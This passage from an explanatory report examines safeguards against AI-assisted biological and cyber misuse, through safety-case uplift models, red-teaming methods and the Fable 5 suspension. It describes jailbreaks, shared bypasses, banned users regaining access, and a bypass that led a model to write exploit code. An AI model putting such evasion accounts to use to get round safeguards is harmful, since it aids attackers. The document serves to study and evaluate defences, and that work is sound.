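| Manage access to information | Fewer people can get the data and tools most open to misuse | Filtered training data, verified access |
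| Disrupt access to materials | An attacker with good instructions still can't build the weapon | Support for DNA screening |
| Detect misuse | Authorities can act before an attack | Account monitoring, warnings to other companies |
| Deter attacks | An attacker expects to be caught or to achieve little | Models for vaccine and outbreak research |

The lead author, Steph Guerra, told Axios that most of the dangerous thresholds had not yet been crossed. She was more concerned about open biological tools and data, many of them from universities, than about those that drug companies already keep private. A fairly small model trained on good genetic data can do advanced design work, so controls on the largest language models would not cover this danger.

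Restricting data could slow the research that leads to new medicines. Guerra proposes tiered access, in which legitimate scientists can still use the datasets most relevant to misuse. This would extend the burden of verification from the customers of a few AI companies to many biologists.

RAND also treats preparedness for outbreaks as a form of deterrence. If a country can recognise a new disease in days and produce a vaccine quickly, an attacker has less reason to expect mass casualties. This may do little to discourage someone who acts irrationally or wants only to cause fear. But preparedness also saves lives if deterrence fails, and in natural epidemics.

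### The UK AI Biosecurity Lab

In November 2026 the UK set up an AI Biosecurity Lab to use AI for research on diseases, medicines and vaccines, and to ensure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. The government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million. Google DeepMind will work with the lab on research and plans to give it trusted access to its Gemini models and specialised science models. The lab is part of a wider £165 million national programme on AI and biosecurity.

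Access to the models may be worth more to the lab than the money, because its staff could study what the strongest systems can do before open models catch up. They could also hold the private test requests for biology classifiers and run them on open models to measure directly how far those models lag behind.

If the companies pay the full amount, they will provide two-thirds of the lab's £300 million. This matters little for vaccine research, but the lab would be a more credible judge of its funders' safeguards if the companies could not withdraw their money or model access after an unfavourable result.

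## Judging whether the protections are enough

Every safeguard fails sometimes, so a developer has to judge whether all of them together make a model safe enough to sell. Test results alone don't settle this, because a developer might know that its classifiers block 95% of a set of attacks and that its monitors catch most repeat offenders, but still not know how much extra harm the model will cause.

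A safety case, the structured argument that some developers' policies call for, has to bridge that gap. Researchers from several organisations, including Redwood Research and the UK's AISI, worked through one for a hypothetical developer in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025). The developer has to show that its model, with safeguards, adds no more than a fixed amount of expected harm per year. The attackers in the example are novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

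### Turning hours into harm

Experts first write a set of requests that an attacker would need answered. A red team then tries to get the safeguarded model to answer them. The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model would be without safeguards) and records how long each tester took. The grades and times give a curve for each tester, showing, for instance, one useful answer after five hours and ten after thirty.

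Bans would distort this measurement because testers who keep losing their accounts have less time to look for jailbreaks. The developer therefore bans nobody during the main test. Instead, it tells testers when they would have lost an account and adds the time needed to replace it to their score. A separate team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account, and experts adjust that time to account for methods that are illegal to try. If a tester works for 30 hours and would have lost four accounts that each take ten hours to replace, the score is 70 hours.

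An uplift model then converts the hours into harm:

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the expected damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how long attackers keep trying, and p(t) is the chance that someone who spends time t succeeds. The integral is the average chance of success across patient and impatient attackers.

The developer calculates the risk without the model, with the unguarded model and with the guarded model, changing only p(t) each time. An attacker using the guarded model gets as far as one using the unguarded model, but only after spending extra time getting past the safeguards. The uplift is the risk with the guarded model minus the risk without the model.

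### An example with invented numbers

Suppose 100 people a year try to make a biological weapon, and each success kills 1,000 people on average. Most give up after ten weeks, but 20 keep going for 40 weeks. The safeguards double the time everything takes, so a person gets as far in 40 weeks with the guarded model as they would in 20 weeks with the unguarded one.

| Time spent | Attackers per year | Chance of success, no model | Unguarded model | Guarded model |
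|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 weeks | 80 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| 40 weeks | 20 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.4% |
| Expected deaths per year | | 28 | 280 | 104 |

Without the model, the attackers succeed about once in 36 years, an average of 28 deaths a year. The model adds 252 expected deaths a year without safeguards and 76 with them. If the developer's limit is 100 added deaths a year, it can release the model only with the safeguards.

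The 20 patient attackers account for 80 of the 104 deaths in the last column, so the answer depends mostly on how well the safeguards slow down someone who has most of a year to try. A red team that tests for two weeks can't measure that. Clymer and colleagues therefore want red-teaming to continue after release, with some testers working for months.

### Do the testers resemble real attackers?

The safety case needs a red team at least as capable as the attackers, so that its results, if anything, overstate the danger. Clymer and colleagues would hire testers for their skill at evading safeguards, pay them bonuses for success and drop the weakest performers. The testers could choose the easiest requests, search the internet and buy jailbreaks from criminals. They should own no shares in the developer, because shareholders gain if the model passes.

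These rules make the testers better than most novices at getting past safeguards. The rules don't help if the dangerous users aren't novices, or never send the kind of request on the experts' list. Anthropic's five biology cases involved working scientists who obscured the purpose of their research, as McPhillips reported in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. A red team trying to extract plainly forbidden answers would have learned little about such users. A developer would need a separate safety case for them, which would be harder to write because experts can't easily say which of these users' requests are harmful.

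### Estimating something that almost never happens

The chances of success in the example are too small for any experiment to measure directly. To show with 95% confidence that a novice's chance is below 0.1%, researchers would need to test about 3,000 novices and see none succeed. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had 153 participants, and it stopped well short of making a weapon.

Experts therefore have to supply most of the numbers, including how many people try. The risk model also holds this number fixed, although a capable chatbot might tempt people who otherwise wouldn't have tried. If it attracted another 100 attackers like the first 100, the guarded model would add 180 expected deaths a year instead of 76, and the developer would exceed its limit even though its safeguards were no weaker.

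Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs and say that some of its assumptions are false. They deal with this by choosing pessimistic values, but warn that developers who are too pessimistic will raise false alarms and burden themselves unnecessarily. The model is more useful for comparing options than for producing a reliable estimate of risk. In the example, it shows that slowing the patient attackers matters most, even if the true death toll is ten times higher or lower than assumed.

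### Safeguards that fail together

The case for stacking imperfect safeguards assumed that they fail independently. Clymer and colleagues partly avoid this assumption by having testers attack the model's refusal training and its classifiers at the same time. If one trick gets past both, the testers will succeed quickly, and the estimated risk will rise.

The uplift model assumes that attackers work independently, which stops being true once someone shares a jailbreak. In the example, if one attacker in five gets a method that makes the safeguards useless, the added deaths rise from 76 to 111. Bans can fail in a similar way. When the operator of the chikungunya platform got back into Claude after a ban, so did its customers. Each of those scientists spent almost no time getting around the ban, regardless of what a test of identity checks would have shown.

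A safeguard can also be switched off. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where contractors rate the model's answers, from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. A red team testing the public service would not have noticed the gap. The final claim in Clymer and colleagues' safety case is that the safeguards will stay in place. They support it with little more than the developer's own commitments and the observation that outsiders probably can't remove the safeguards. The contractor episode suggests this claim needs its own evidence, such as routine checks on every route to the model.

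### Can repairs come in time?

Clymer and colleagues describe a developer that keeps testing after release and promises to fix a problem, or restrict access, within a month of seeing that risk is on course to exceed the limit. They chose one month arbitrarily, then checked whether it was short enough by simulating the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak that defeated every safeguard. In the simulation, risk took three months to pass the limit because the attackers still had weeks of work to do.

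In the example above, if the added deaths climb steadily from 76 to 252 over a year, they pass 100 after about seven weeks. A month to respond is then enough only if the developer notices the jailbreak within three weeks.

For cyberattacks, a month could be far too long. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reported in December 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra had completed AISI's most difficult simulated attack in just over five hours, without human help. The network had no human defenders, and AISI ran the models without the safeguards that normally block such work, so a customer could not have got this result just by asking. But an attacker who got past the safeguards might finish an attack long before anyone repaired them. Clymer and colleagues say their method doesn't suit harms that happen quickly or take only a few requests, and they leave that problem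 open. For such harms, a developer needs safeguards that work the first time, or software that can pause an account within minutes.

### How much effort safeguards demand now

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has the best independent evidence on how long it takes to get past safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 says that its testers had found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested, but that finding them had become harder. For biological misuse, an expert needed about 40 times as long to find one in a newer model as in one released six months earlier. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours, and adds that protection still varies between companies.

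In the uplift model, even a fortyfold increase can add little protection. Ten weeks of full-time work is 400 hours. If a universal jailbreak takes ten hours to find and then works for every request, finding it takes 2.5% of the attacker's time, and the guarded model is almost as dangerous as the unguarded one. The safeguards protect more than this calculation suggests, because AISI's testers are specialists and a novice might need far longer or never succeed. An attacker also risks losing the account while practising. Even so, the result means that in late 2025 a developer could not rely on jailbreak resistance alone against a skilled person.

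Later models have probably improved on this. In June 2026 Anthropic said that government testers, outside firms and its own staff had attacked Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak, although AISI had made progress towards one. Anthropic's figure is the total time many people spent without succeeding, while AISI's figure is the time one expert took to succeed, so comparing them doesn't show how much harder Fable 5 was to break.

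The tests also lead to fixes. AISI reports that its biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of weaknesses, including new routes to universal jailbreaks.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Soon after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its cyber safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The researchers' report reached the US government.

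On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control order that barred all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client briefing from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on AI.

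Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order did not explain the security concern in any detail and that the government had described the bypass only verbally. Anthropic called the suspension a misunderstanding. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that the administration had also asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted.

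Over the next two weeks, Anthropic, the government and Amazon reviewed the evidence together. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. On 26 June, the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the two weeks had been spent ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

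The settlement inconvenienced honest users, because the new classifier flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, faster warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

The repair took less than three weeks, within the month that Clymer and colleagues allow. That is encouraging, but the model was offline at the time, so no attacker could use the bypass while Anthropic fixed it. The bypass was also a single known technique, and a method that defeated every safeguard at once would probably take longer to fix.

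### Must a developer stop every bypass?

Bove reports that the government acted on national security grounds because it feared that hostile actors could jailbreak the models. It never said publicly how serious a bypass has to be before it will act, so its standard has to be inferred from what it did. It took a model away from hundreds of millions of people over one technique, which looks like very little tolerance for bypasses. Yet it later lifted the controls while Anthropic was still saying openly that people would find more jailbreaks. It therefore accepted a repair and closer cooperation without requiring a model that nobody could jailbreak.

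Anthropic objected that a narrow potential jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a commercial model, and that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. It supports a government power to block unsafe releases, but wants the legal process to be transparent and based on technical facts.

Anthropic also distinguished between kinds of jailbreak. A minor jailbreak only gets answers to the probably harmless requests that Anthropic's classifiers block as a safety margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak, unlike a universal one, unlocks only a specific dangerous behaviour. Anthropic classed every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 as minor. It found that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws that Amazon reported Fable 5 identifying, and that even its small Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the same demonstration.

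If those tests are right, the bypass added almost nothing to the help an attacker could already get elsewhere without a jailbreak. The evidence comes mainly from Anthropic, which had a lot of money at stake, but it named the models it tested, so others can repeat the comparison. Anthropic also says researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

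People outside the dispute disagreed about how dangerous the flaw was and why Amazon had reported it. Fortune (2026) reported that dozens of security executives had signed a letter that weekend. It also quoted an analyst who said that Amazon, which also sells rival models, would often regard Anthropic as "the enemy". Amazon's motives don't affect whether the bypass worked. Some reports suggested that the company had gone to Anthropic before it went to the White House.

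The government's caution was reasonable. On 12 June, Fable 5 had been public for three days, and a technique that looks narrow on the first day may turn out to work much more widely once more people have tried it. A government can reverse a suspension, but it can't take back answers an attacker has already received. These reasons support a short pause while experts investigate, but not a permanent requirement that developers prevent every bypass before release. Nobody can meet that requirement, and it would have ruled out every system AISI had tested by late 2025.

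Jailbreaks should be judged by how much serious help they give beyond what people can already get, and not only by how many kinds of harmful request they unlock. Anthropic usually rates a narrow harmful jailbreak as low or moderate in severity because it limits what the attacker can do. That makes sense for a cyber intrusion, which takes many different steps, but it is less reassuring for biology, where a team might be stuck on a single problem and need only one kind of answer.

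Anthropic's proposed severity scale moves in this direction. It is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, and the June version scores four things:

| Criterion | A jailbreak scores high if |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | It gives help well beyond existing tools, including weaker models |
| Breadth | It works for many different offensive tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning it into an attack takes little skill or effort |
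| Discoverability | Anyone can find it online |

The June proposal didn't explain how to combine the scores, although the method could decide the result. Suppose each criterion runs from 0 to 10. A well-known trick that adds nothing to what other tools provide might score 0, 6, 10 and 10, totaling 26. A secret method that greatly helps experts with one dangerous task might score 10, 2, 5 and 1, totaling 18. Adding the scores would rank the harmless trick higher, while multiplying them would bring the trick's score to zero, which is closer to what the uplift model implies.

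A shared scale might have shortened the June dispute, but only if someone other than the developer had checked the scores. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners, which it did in late June, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'*.

### Letting outsiders look

Anthropic published an argument of this kind when it activated its ASL-3 protections. The *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argues that the safeguards meet the company's own standard for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The public version leaves out trade secrets, information that could help attackers and preliminary analyses. There are good reasons to withhold some of this, but readers have to take part of the argument on trust unless an outsider with full access has checked it.

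*Review of the CB risk determination*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticised Anthropic for basing its judgement of Claude Mythos 5.1's chemical and biological risk largely on subjective evidence and for disclosing no independent assessment of the non-public material. It called for a third party to see all the data, ask follow-up questions and publish its conclusions.

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, which measures AI abilities, desks, company computers and roughly the same internal access as its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly object to these redactions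 without revealing what they cover.

METR has been willing to disagree with a developer in public. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. That part concerned AI systems that automate research, not misuse by customers.

SecureBio, the biosecurity non-profit behind the Virology Capabilities Test, is the more relevant reviewer for biological misuse. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and has published a pilot review of the previous report. But SecureBio is in the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers, where reviewers carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Anthropic says it may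 give SecureBio more access and freedom after this review. For now, SecureBio has less freedom than METR to criticise the biology safeguards, even though it is better qualified to assess them.

Anthropic has a better reason for caution in biology, since a careless report could help someone make a weapon. The middle tier already deals with that problem by letting the company remove dangerous details but not decide whether the criticism appears.

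Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic requires its evaluators to own no part of the company and not to depend on it for money, and compares them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued that banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established procedure, whereas "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week and hoped it would become standard.

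Bank examiners also work for a regulator, while Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that both companies wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. METR has proposed terms for all developers, including private interviews with staff, quick publication, and disclosure of any redactions or limits on access.

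Governments provide most of the comparable checks at other companies. AISI tests leading models before launch, and its staff's jobs don't depend on a developer's approval. But it needs developers to give it access, and politics can interfere with that. *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* (Collins, 2026) reported in October that President Trump had asked AI companies to hold models back from UK testers until US testing was finished, and that the UK was trying to keep its early access. If British testers get a model later, they have less time to find weaknesses before customers start using it.

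### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic filed to sell its shares to the public in October 2026, and US law requires such a filing to describe the risks to investors. The list of risks takes up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the list includes "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

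Anthropic concedes that attackers may get around its classifiers and monitoring, and that these systems may become outdated or be disabled by accident. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company also admits its identity checks vary with the channel customers use, which may limit its ability to keep malicious people out. Anthropic can't guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate or that it will correctly identify which abilities to restrict. If AI begins to build its own successors, new models might arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate them and put safeguards on them.

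Companies have a legal incentive to list everything that could go wrong, and Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists are common. A warning in the filing is therefore weak evidence that the danger is large. But some of these warnings describe things that have already happened, such as the contractors' eleven months without the biology classifiers.
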